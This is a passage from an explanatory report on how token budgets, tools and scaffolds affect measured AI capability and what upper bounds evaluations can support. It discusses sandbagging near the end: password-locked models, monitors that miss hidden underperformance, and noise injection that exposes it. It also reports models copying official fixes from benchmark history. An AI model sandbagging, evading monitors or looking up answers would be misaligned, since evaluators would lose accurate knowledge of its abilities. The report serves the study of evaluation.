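McFadyen and colleagues divide the improvement into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. For tasks within its reach, *efficiency* is the number of output tokens the model needs, and *reliability* is the share of runs in which it succeeds. The researchers compared models on five of the benchmarks and a set of 71 hacking exercises. Newer models had greater reach on all six, were more reliable on all but HealthBench, and were more efficient on only four. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which take more tokens, so this comparison could hide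 a gain in efficiency. The researchers therefore repeated it on tasks that every model could solve and found a similar overall pattern.

Reach and reliability overlap. A model that solves a task in 10% of its runs has only an 8% chance of at least two successes in five runs. If the rate rises to 50%, the chance is 81%. Some tasks that newer models "unlocked" may therefore be ones that older models could already solve occasionally, as in the comparisons between base models and trained models in the previous section. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

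*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Eliassi-Rad, 2026) reports a similar split between models of different sizes. In one family of distilled reasoning models, the chance of success fell roughly exponentially as problems got longer, as it would if the error rate per step were constant. Larger models could solve longer problems, with diminishing returns, but they did not systematically use fewer tokens.

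### Time horizons at two budgets

AISI summarises models' results on its hacking exercises with a *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. For one recent model, the estimated horizon was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. The same increase in budget raised the horizon for the best models from about 2 hours to 14. The trend over the past year's models was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the measured rate of progress depends on the budget.

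Long tasks need more tokens for the same reason that they take people more hours. Across 289 software and hacking tasks, AISI compared human working time with the smallest number of tokens any model needed. The relation was a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from a different trend, in which the cost of using a model for a given task rises relative to the cost of a person doing it. Both trends raise the token count, but only the second means that models are becoming more expensive to use for the same work.

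If tokens had been the only limit, the power law predicts that 20 times as many would have been enough for tasks at least 20 times as long, but the horizons grew only six- or sevenfold. Part of the gap may arise because the power law uses the successful run that took the fewest tokens, by any model, while the horizon requires one model to succeed 80% of the time. Slips and missing skills could account for the rest.

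The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation. In AISI's study of how fast cyber capability is advancing, the longest task in the suite was 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six every time under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap, which clearly shows that its limit on that task was a resource limit.

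AISI knows that 2.5 million tokens is too few to show what the models can do. It keeps the cap because without it the models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated, and because using the same cap makes results comparable over time. Larger budgets are also expensive. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) reports that by August 2026 some evaluations of the most advanced models needed hundreds of millions of tokens.

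### Going beyond the compute used in training

During reinforcement learning, a model is trained on tasks within some range of lengths, and what it learns may not work on runs a hundred times as long. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, uses *compute extrapolation* to mean gains that continue beyond the amount of compute per task used in training.

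Tillman defines this amount, *N*, so that 99% of the training compute went to tasks that used no more than *N* each. Taking the single largest task instead would let one outlier decide the result, although the model would have learned little from it. Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The *ceiling* is the multiple of *N* at which gains stop. If performance improves up to 20*N* and no further, the ceiling is 20. The *slope* compares gains beyond *N* with the trend below it. If *f* is a curve fitted to performance up to *N*, the slope *p* at a larger amount of compute *C* is the number for which

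performance at *C* = *f*(*N*) + *p* × [*f*(*C*) − *f*(*N*)].

Suppose a model scores 50% at *N*, and its score has been rising by 10 points with each tenfold increase. The trend predicts 70% at 100*N*. If the model scores 60% there, the slope is 0.5. If it stays at 50%, the slope is 0.

The slope measures how much the model has learned to use a resource. If it is 0, a larger budget won't help the model without retraining, so its failures beyond *N* are algorithm limits. If the slope is positive, at least some of those failures are resource limits.

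The maze networks of Bansal and colleagues are a small example in which the training compute is known. They were trained with at most 30 iterations and solved most of the largest mazes with about 2,000, so their ceiling was at least 60 times the maximum used in training.

For language models the evidence is less direct, because companies don't publish *N*. Tillman thinks that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from longer chains of thought at about the longest length they had trained on, and that companies began to master extrapolation only within the past year, perhaps only in some fields. Two results described earlier fit this view. Shojaee and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote less as puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, even with most of their budget unused, and the oldest models in the AISI study levelled off first on FrontierMath.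 But either result could have another cause, such as a missing mathematical skill. Long runs are also harder to interpret when summaries keep the context to about 130,000 tokens. A run of 10 million tokens then consists of many calls of familiar length, so a model might need to extrapolate only in the number of calls.

The slope also falls when scores approach the test's maximum. If a model scores 85% at *N* and the trend predicts 105% at 100*N*, even a perfect score gives a slope of only 0.75. Tillman expects higher ceilings in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognise partial progress. AISI similarly finds that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work.

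### When more effort lowers the score

McFadyen and colleagues cite *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a 2025 paper by Gema and colleagues, as evidence that longer runs can also hurt performance. Two small-scale examples are the maze networks that marked the right path and then corrupted it, and the models that abandoned good answers on HealthBench.

Many companies now offer an *effort setting*, which controls how much a model reasons. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, compared the settings of eight models on four benchmarks. At higher effort, models often solved more tasks in total but failed some that they had solved at lower effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high, because it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before.

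Each of these tasks had only one run per setting, so chance could explain the losses. If each of the 13 tasks that changed had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time. Sun and colleagues checked this on another benchmark with four runs per task and found such reversals about as often as chance would produce. Their data show that the model can fail at higher effort on a task it solved at lower effort, but not that higher effort makes it less able to solve that task.

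GPT-5.6-sol also looked up existing solutions more often at higher effort. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the project's history sometimes still contained the official solution. The model opened it on 16% of tasks at low effort and on 75% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted network access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77% to 59%. Part of the apparent benefit of more reasoning had come from finding the official solution, and anyone using the added-resource test would wrongly attribute that part to the model's own procedure.

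Some models learn in training to respond to a keyword for the effort level, while for others the software interrupts the reasoning, so the setting is not a plain token cap either. Switching reasoning off can lengthen a run. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every effort level, it averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort.

*CaveBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about physical apparatus from images, provides somewhat better evidence of real harm. On the same 200 questions, higher effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5% to 74% but lowered that of Google's Gemini from 15.5% to 8%. A drop from 31 correct answers to 16 is harder to explain by chance. *CaveBench* suggests that longer reasoning may use more details of the image, and that a model builds on its mistakes when it misreads them.

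In a live setting, time is also a resource. *LOLPlay* (2026) had models play the video game League of Legends, which doesn't pause while a model reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort and 6 at high effort, though the experiment did not separate the effect of delay from the effect of reasoning.

Sun and colleagues also tried starting every task at the lowest effort and switching to the highest only after a failed check. This did at least as well as constant maximum effort for every model and benchmark. On Terminal-Bench, it raised Kimi K3's success rate from 73% to 84%. Some of that gain must come from having a second attempt, which a retry at the same effort would also provide.

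## Tools and scaffolding

Extra attempts and longer runs give a model more of its own output to work with. Tools and scaffolds add help from outside the model, which may include part of the procedure. In the first section's example, blank paper helped only the column machine, but a calculator would have let both machines succeed.

Most additions to language models fall somewhere between scratch paper, which only holds intermediate work, and a calculator, which carries out the procedure itself. A file for notes, like paper, supplies no procedure. A code interpreter can carry out almost any procedure, but the model has to write it. A scaffold may already contain the structure of the solution, leaving the model only to fill in the steps. The more of the procedure an addition supplies, the less a success shows about what the model can do alone.

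### Memory between moves

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players start without knowing the rules or the goal and have to work out both by acting. The score for each level is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%, where *h* is the number of actions a typical human tester needed and *a* is the number the model needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%.

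Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on these games in one setup and 70.3% in another. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two setups, though it covers an earlier version of the model. In the standard setup, the model carries forward the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the adapter.

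The adapter contains no information about the games, so by the added-resource test most of the lost points reflect a resource limit. The missing resource was memory, and more reasoning could not replace it. With the adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7%, far more than it scored at maximum effort without the adapter. At the "none" setting, the adapter should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller history of the game.

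OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the problem, which the company had noticed in July. The official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

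ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to the news site The Decoder. It also believes that a future general AI should succeed when it has to decide for itself what to write down. That is reasonable to test, but it measures note-taking as well as puzzle-solving. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available to them, so they may never have learned to write notes that replace it.

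The choice of setup also changes the ranking. Faisal puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 81.2% in the standard setup, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. In the table on ARC Prize's *Results* page, which appears to list adapter scores for these models, GPT-6.2 leads with 100% to Fable's 97.72%.

### A computer for searching and calculating

A coding agent is a language model with access to files, a command line and usually Python. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026) gave such agents a complete log of every ARC-AGI-3 board they had seen and every action they had taken. The log raised scores by 16 to 21 percentage points for each of three models, even though the agents could already keep notes in files. Scores also rose steadily as the agents got better ways to search the log, from reading it to writing programs that analysed it. Extra tools for taking notes added little. With a complete log, an agent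 can look up a detail once it knows that it matters, instead of having to guess in advance what to write down.

ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra with this log. In a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another for moving patrols. The scaffold contained none of these programs, so the procedures came from the model, although the computer ran them.

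Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested how much is gained by prescribing a method. The simplest version of his agent kept a written description of each game. Other versions had to maintain a program that simulated the game, and the most elaborate one also had to simplify this program and check it against the recorded moves. Together with OpenAI's results, his experiments show what the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved on the public games with increasing support:

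| Setup | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official software | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's two settings | Earlier reasoning and summaries | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with a written description | Files, a command line and Python | Every level, with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline |
| Coding agent with a checked simulation | A prescribed method and checking programs | Every level, with less than half the human baseline's actions |

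The largest improvement came with the general computer. The prescribed method saved some actions, but at maximum reasoning effort the model completed every level without it. With the older GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, a better model or more reasoning often mattered more than the choice of method. The results in the table come from two teams whose setups differed in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol is also newer than the public games, so Rodionov does not treat the results as evidence about unseen games.

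### Long inputs as data

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes language models that use code to do some of their reading. Such a model initially receives only basic information about its input, such as the length and opening words, while the full text is stored as a variable in a Python session. The model writes code to search the text, split it and, if useful, send pieces to another copy of itself or to a smaller model. Only short extracts of the results return to its context window.

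The researchers compared this method with GPT-5 reading the input directly. In the last column of the table, GPT-5's code could also call the smaller GPT-5-mini.

| Task | Input length in tokens | Reading directly | Code only | Code and calls to a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA (questions about software) | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (facts spread over 1,000 documents) | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
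| OOLONG (labelling and counting entries) | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs (finding matching pairs of entries) | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 |

GPT-5's context window holds 272,000 tokens, too few for the BrowseComp-Plus documents, so its score of zero there reflects a resource limit. The OOLONG-Pairs input would fit in the window eight times over, but GPT-5 still failed almost completely because the task requires so many comparisons. A list of 1,000 entries has 499,500 pairs, which a short program can check quickly but a model could hardly write out one by one.

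OOLONG shows that code alone cannot label questions by their meaning, because that requires understanding them. With only code, GPT-5 did worse than when it read the list directly. It did better once its programs could pass small batches of entries to a language model. The best results came from using language models to interpret the text and ordinary code to keep track of it.

The scaffold encourages the model to split up the input, but the model has to decide how for each task. These successes are therefore good evidence that GPT-5 can devise a suitable procedure and express it as code, but not that it could carry out the same procedure in its written reasoning. A gap between these two abilities also appeared when models wrote programs for Tower of Hanoi.

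The small model Qwen3-8B struggled in the same scaffold until researchers trained it on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the scaffold. Its scores then rose by a median of 28%, even though the examples came from unrelated tasks, so its earlier failures were partly due to its learned algorithm.

A model with a general computer can also use it to look up the answer, as GPT-5.6-sol did on SWE-bench Pro. Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts on the same benchmark. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score fell by less than 63% because the model could often write a fix when it couldn't look one up.

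### The test machine's own limits

A model that runs programs also depends on the machine that runs them. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes tests of the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different hardware allowances. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. The allowances ranged from a strict setting, where the system stopped any task that exceeded its recommended amount even for a moment, to no limit at all.

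The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without resource limits than under the strictest setting, and infrastructure failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5% of tasks. Up to three times the recommended amount, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes, and success rates did not change by more than chance would explain. Most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, success rose by almost 4 points while infrastructure failures fell by only 1.6, so the model must have solved some tasks with methods that needed more memory.

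One task requires fitting a statistical model under a tight memory limit. Some language models start by installing a large set of standard Python packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish within the limit. The first group fails because of a resource limit, although training those models to write programs that use less memory would also fix the problem.

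On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, providing five times the usual amount raised scores by only 1.54 points. Differences of this size are hard to separate from chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a score based on one attempt per task can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which attempt is used. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless the hardware settings are known and match.

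### A million moves without an error

The next two cases use scaffolds that contain much more of the solution. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), a system called MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves.

MAKER calls a language model separately for each move. Each call receives the current position and returns one move and the resulting position, which the scaffold passes to the next call, so no call has to process a long history. Several calls work on the same move independently, and the scaffold accepts an answer once it has *k* more votes than any other. It also discards badly formatted responses, since a formatting error may be a sign that the reasoning went wrong too.

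Suppose that each call is right with probability *p*, and that all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The chance that the vote selects the right move is then

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If one call in 100 is wrong, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, so raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong decision about 99 times less likely. Requiring a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error, and requiring four gives 99%. The table shows the smallest lead that gives at least a 95% chance.

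| Errors per call | 10 disks (about a thousand moves) | 20 disks (about a million) | 30 disks (about a billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a solution with a thousand times as many moves needs a lead only one to three votes larger. With one error in 100 calls and a lead of four, the system needs a little over four calls per move on average. The total number of calls therefore grows only slightly faster than the length of the solution. Voting on complete solutions would fail, because the system would almost never produce a correct one.

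The voting method fails if the model's most likely move in some position is wrong. It also depends on how the task is divided. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had tried short requests without voting, and these did not prevent the collapse. Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given and left open how to find good divisions. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of one-step calls on Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, has the model write out each step in a format that separates errors in choosing a move from errors in updating the position.

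Meyerson and colleagues found that small models without special reasoning training are good enough for this job, which fits the view that most of the achievement belongs to the system. The model has to get one move right most of the time, while the scaffold stores the position, repeats the step a million times and removes the errors. The run is strong evidence that a system can complete a very long task even when single steps are unreliable, if someone can divide the task into steps and compare the answers. It is not evidence that the model could follow the procedure for a million moves on its own.

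### Scaffolds written by a stronger model

People designed MAKER, but language models can design scaffolds too. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked capable "builder" models to write scaffolds for weaker "target" models, whose weights stayed fixed. The tasks came from four benchmarks about what characters in a story know, believe or want. Each builder had 195 questions with answers to practise on, and the researchers then tested its scaffold on the full set of 3,900.

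GPT-5.4-mini was the target in 57 of the 72 runs. It scored 48.8% without a scaffold and averaged 76.3% with one. Every builder's scaffolds improved its average score, and the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5, raised its score to 91.2%. The other runs used a stronger target, Gemini-3.5-flash, whose score rose from 76.1% to 87.1% on average.

Few of the scaffolds relied on more sampling, and only three of the 57 for GPT-5.4-mini used voting. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to fixed code, separate handling of each benchmark and strict rules for answer format. They think the builder works out the structure of a task once and turns it into a program, so the target doesn't have to work it out for every question.

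The scaffolds left the target more to do on some benchmarks than on others. Many questions in BigToM depend on whether a character saw something change, and builders often turned this into fixed rules. Scaffolds by GPT-5.5 averaged 100% there, but where such rules produce the answer by themselves, the score is no evidence about the target. On MuMA-ToM, which involves several characters' goals and beliefs about each other, the scaffolds almost always left the answer to the target. GPT-5.4-mini's score still rose from 47% to 86% with GPT-5.5's scaffolds, so the model had an ability that the plain prompt did not bring out.

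The starting scores are also somewhat suspect. BigToM's questions have two options, and both target models scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although Gemini-3.5-flash scored 98% on MuMA-ToM. On MMToM-QA, which also has two options, GPT-5.4-mini scored 41%, worse than guessing. The prompt or the answer format may have misled the models. Every scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini enforced the answer format, so part of the gain may come from correcting a format problem rather than from supplying reasoning.

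GPT-5.4-mini was also one of the builders. The scaffolds it wrote for itself raised its average score by 19 points to 68.1%, while scaffolds by GPT-5.5 raised it by 39 points. So GPT-5.4-mini's own weights were enough for about half of the larger gain, once it had worked examples, a coding environment and time to revise. The other half required a stronger builder to supply the procedure, so it reflects an algorithm limit.

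### Pen and paper

One reply is that people are also judged with pen and paper. Everyone accepts that an engineer who writes down intermediate results can calculate, so it may seem unfair to test a model without its tools.

The reply is convincing for plain memory. Paper, files and logs store what is written in them and add no steps. The provider adapter is an even smaller aid than paper, because it mostly lets the model keep its own earlier work, as human players of ARC-AGI-3 could do in their heads. Comparing the model with people therefore seems fairer with the adapter than without it, although people forget things and the adapter's memory may be better than theirs.

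Comparing the model to a person with paper is less convincing when the model has a code interpreter, because the person still carries out every step, while a program carries out the steps for the model. An engineer with a laptop would be a better comparison. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its tests with the searchable log. Its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so it treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

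The closest human equivalent to a scaffold like MAKER is an office where several clerks receive a form that breaks a calculation into single lines, and a supervisor compares their answers. The office may produce excellent results, but they would not show that each clerk understood the whole calculation. Anyone who only wants to know whether the job will get done can judge the office as a whole.

### Replacing the model

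Human comparisons do not establish how much the model contributes in a particular case. A more direct control is to keep the scaffold and replace the model with a weaker one or a plain program.

A program that solves Tower of Hanoi is easy to write. It alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk. If this program replaced the model, MAKER would finish without any voting. The length of the run therefore reflects the scaffold, and the only thing left to measure in the model is its accuracy on single moves.

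Qian and colleagues compared two models with and without UserHarness, a human-designed scaffold. Without it, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% and Gemini-3.5-flash 76.1%. With it, they scored 93.9% and 94.1%. The gap shrank from 27.3 points to 0.2, so the scaffold must have supplied whatever the weaker model lacked on these questions.

The recursive scaffold gives the opposite result. GPT-5 and the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B both scored zero on BrowseComp-Plus when they had to read the documents directly. With code but no calls to other models, GPT-5 scored 88.0 and Qwen3-Coder 46.0. On OOLONG-Pairs, GPT-5 rose from 0.1 to 43.9 and Qwen3-Coder from 0.1 to 17.3. The scaffold was the same, so the differences that direct reading had hidden come from the models, which had to write the programs.

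To isolate the effect of a scaffold, a comparison must change only the scaffold. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a heavily compressed open model that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition, more than GPT-6.2 Astra achieved in the standard setup. But Frieder's system had persistent files and a coding agent's software, and the work also included further training, so the score doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the weights.

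A program without a neural network can also provide a baseline for a whole benchmark. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes one that searches for short rules and solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. A system that combines a language model with a similar search would have to beat that figure before its score counted as evidence of the model's ability.

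Neither replacement is enough by itself. If a weaker model does equally well, both models may still contribute something the scaffold lacks. In UserHarness, for example, both models may be able to understand the sentences of a story, which a simple program could not. If a weaker model does badly, it may be unable to use the scaffold, as Qwen3-8B was before its extra training, even though it could perform the underlying task another way.

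## What a capability evaluation can bound

A company deciding whether to release a model may want to know that the model cannot do something, such as break into a well-defended computer network. Evaluations are much better at showing what a model can do. If a model completes a task, it can do that task with that setup, even if it fails later, so a success gives a lower bound on its ability. A failure gives an upper bound only for the resources the evaluators tried, because the model may still succeed with more tokens, more attempts or a better scaffold.

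The success has to be genuine, of course, unlike a software fix that the model copied from the project's history.

Missing information can set an upper bound on performance that holds for any number of tokens. Liu (2026), in *LLM Capability Limits*, separates what a system's information and tools make possible from what the system achieves within a budget. Suppose the task is to say whether two random bits differ, and the system sees only the first. The first bit carries no information about the answer, so the system will be right half the time however long it reasons, unless it gets new information. In most evaluations, however, the model has the information it needs, or the tools to get it, and the open question is whether it can use them.

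### The premises of an upper bound

The claim "this model cannot do X with resources up to R" needs an argument with at least these premises:

1. The evaluators' prompts and settings brought out the best the model can do in their scaffold.
2. The score stopped rising before the resources reached R, and the test setup did not cause this.
3. No other scaffold would do better within R.
4. Nobody can cheaply retrain the model to do X.
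5. The model was trying to do X.

A claim about fixed weights doesn't need the premise about retraining, but a claim about what people could do with the model does.

Even developers sometimes fail to elicit a model's full capability. Reviewing its own tests in October 2024, Anthropic (2026) found that some of them had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models. Evaluators can't list the techniques they haven't thought of, but they can report how much their latest efforts raised the score. If the last week of work on the prompts still raised it, they had not yet reached the model's best.

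A cap on turns or a time limit can cause a plateau, and McFadyen and colleagues warn that weak gains in their AISI study are "a property of our protocol". The study set a total budget of millions of tokens and also limited each call to the model to 16,000 reasoning tokens. A flat curve over total tokens therefore doesn't rule out gains from longer reasoning within a single call. The researchers chose 16,000 because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there, but the best limit for a hard mathematics problem may be different.

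They also deliberately used one simple scaffold, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound. The premise about scaffolds is probably the hardest to defend by testing, since a scaffold can supply part of the procedure and there are unlimited possible scaffolds. If a search by capable builder models, like the one Qian and colleagues ran, found no improvement, the premise would at least be more credible.

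### Fine-tuning as a check

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, can raise performance above an evaluation's upper bound. It can also test whether the model already had the ability. If a model starts to succeed after training on a few examples, the examples probably didn't teach it the whole skill, because they contain too little information.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes two studies of models with hidden abilities. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often restored the hidden ability without the password. Hofstätter and colleagues found that better prompts were enough to recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions. On a programming task, however, one of their models regained its ability only after fine-tuning,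 so failing to elicit an ability by prompting is not good evidence that the model lacks it.

The check becomes harder to interpret as the number of examples grows, because training can teach the model the procedure, as the worked sequences did in Qu's experiments. As a control, evaluators could train a similar model known to lack the ability on the same examples, then test both models on problems unlike the examples. If only the evaluated model improves, it probably had the ability before this training.

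If fine-tuning fixes a failure, the failure counts as an algorithm limit, but in practice the cost of retraining and who can do it matter more than the label. Anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model. If a company keeps the weights to itself, outsiders can fine-tune the model only as far as the company allows, unless they steal the weights.

### A model that holds back

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) notes that tests for dangerous capabilities assume that the model is doing its best and not *sandbagging*, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. In October 2026, Mahran argued formally that evaluators who see only a model's behaviour need this assumption.

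The argument describes an agent by the inputs it can tell apart. Suppose an examiner can tell red from green but not scarlet from crimson. An examinee who sees all these differences can always answer as if scarlet and crimson were the same colour, so the examiner can't detect the sharper eyesight. An examinee who can't tell red from green must respond to both in the same way, which the examiner will notice after showing both. Passing the test proves that the examinee sees at least the differences the examiner sees, but puts no limit on what else the examinee sees. Failing proves an inability only if the examinee was trying to pass.

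In an *echo test*, the examiner accepts any reply that looks to them the same as what they sent. Mahran shows that no other test the examiner can grade reveals more about which differences the examinee can see. Pressing the examinee harder doesn't raise this lower bound on what it can distinguish, though an examiner who could see finer differences would.

If a strong model gives exactly the answers that a weaker model would give, no evaluator can tell the two apart by their answers. A safety argument based on behaviour alone therefore has to assume that the model is cooperative.

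The theorems are about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for most abilities but not sufficient. For example, a program that only copies its input passes the echo test. The theorems also show only that a successful way of hiding ability exists, not that a model can find it. To imitate a weaker model exactly, a stronger one has to predict which mistakes the weaker one would make.

In practice, models hide their capabilities imperfectly. In a study by Li and colleagues that Mahran discusses, researchers told models to underperform on purpose while another model monitored their written reasoning and answers. The monitor caught most of the successful attempts, missing 2% to 6% when the models didn't know about it and 16% to 36% when they did.

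Evaluators can also alter a model's weights rather than only test its behaviour. Tice and colleagues added random noise to the weights of models that were sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. Noise normally makes a model worse, but it often improved these models, probably because it disrupted the sandbagging before it destroyed the ability. When a system instruction caused the sandbagging, scores rose significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. The researchers had induced most of the sandbagging through instructions or training, so it is less clear how well the method would work on a model that sandbagged without being made to.

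The added-resource test can't detect sandbagging either. A model that is deliberately underperforming will fail whether it gets a thousand tokens or a million, so the result will look like an algorithm limit.

### Extrapolating a rising curve

Evaluators often can't test at the largest budgets that matter, so they extrapolate from smaller ones. In the AISI study, for example, the six models' average on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points, from 50.8% to 62.5%, between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The table shows five extrapolations, each under a different assumption, and all five fit these two measurements exactly.

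| Assumption for each further tenfold increase in tokens | 100 million tokens | 1 billion tokens | Tokens needed for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rises by another 11.7 points | 74% | 86% | 320 million |
| The odds of success rise by the same factor, 1.6 | 73% | 81% | 680 million |
| The failure rate falls by the same proportion, 24% | 71% | 78% | 2.1 billion |
| Each gain is half the one before | 68% | 71% | Never reached |
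| No further gain | 62.5% | 62.5% | Never reached |

The claim that these models would stay below 80% with up to a billion tokens is false under the first two assumptions and true under the other three. Two measurements give no reason to prefer any of the five over the others. More measurements would help, but curves that agree closely over the tested range can still diverge beyond it.

A straight line can't continue forever on a percentage scale, and here it would pass 100% at about 16 billion tokens. The scale also affects forecasts of how an ability will spread. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove that the gap between the leaders and developers with small fixed budgets eventually closes on any measure that has a maximum, but that on some measures without one the leaders can pull further ahead forever. A forecast based on the share of benchmark problems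 solved may therefore suggest that an ability will soon be cheap, while one based on the length of tasks the same models can complete suggests the opposite.

Records of how the runs ended provide a much tighter bound than the curve does. On FrontierMath, only 5.0% of runs with feedback and 5.8% of runs without it used up their tokens. All the others ended because the model had solved the problem or kept repeating the same answer, so a larger budget would not have prolonged them. Even if every run that ran out of tokens had succeeded, the average would have reached only about 68%. Reaching 74% would require changing the stopping rule or the scaffold, not just increasing the token budget.

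### Why the diagnosis matters

If a model fails for lack of resources, an evaluator has to forecast what its users will be able to afford. Suppose a test run costs $100 and success would take 100 times as many tokens. A run that long would cost $10,000, which many companies could pay today. Its cost would fall to $100 in between six and seven years if token prices halve every year, or in two years if they fall tenfold every year.

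An algorithm limit can last as long as the weights do, but it can also end suddenly for all users when someone publishes a fine-tuned version or a scaffold that can do the task. The price of tokens is therefore the wrong indicator of when it will end. A resource limit is more likely to end gradually, starting with the users who have the most money.

Evaluators often can't tell whether a limit comes from a model's algorithm or its resources. The counting failures that Dai and Fan measured looked like algorithm limits in most models, but in DeepSeek-V3.2 the limit was the number of tokens. When the cause is unclear, it seems prudent to forecast when each kind of limit might be overcome, and to trust the bound only until the earlier date.

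### Thresholds and safety margins

The leading developers publish frameworks that define dangerous capability thresholds and describe what the company will do when a model reaches one. When a company concludes that a model is still below a threshold, it is relying on an upper bound on the model's capability.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches a critical level. They include a "safety buffer" to allow for progress until the next full assessment. Google tries to test models with suitable scaffolding and computation, so that the results also cover systems that others will probably build with them. It says its tests should be conservative because others may put much more effort into eliciting capabilities than it does. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than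 Google. The passages on testing don't specify a token budget, number of attempts or buffer size.

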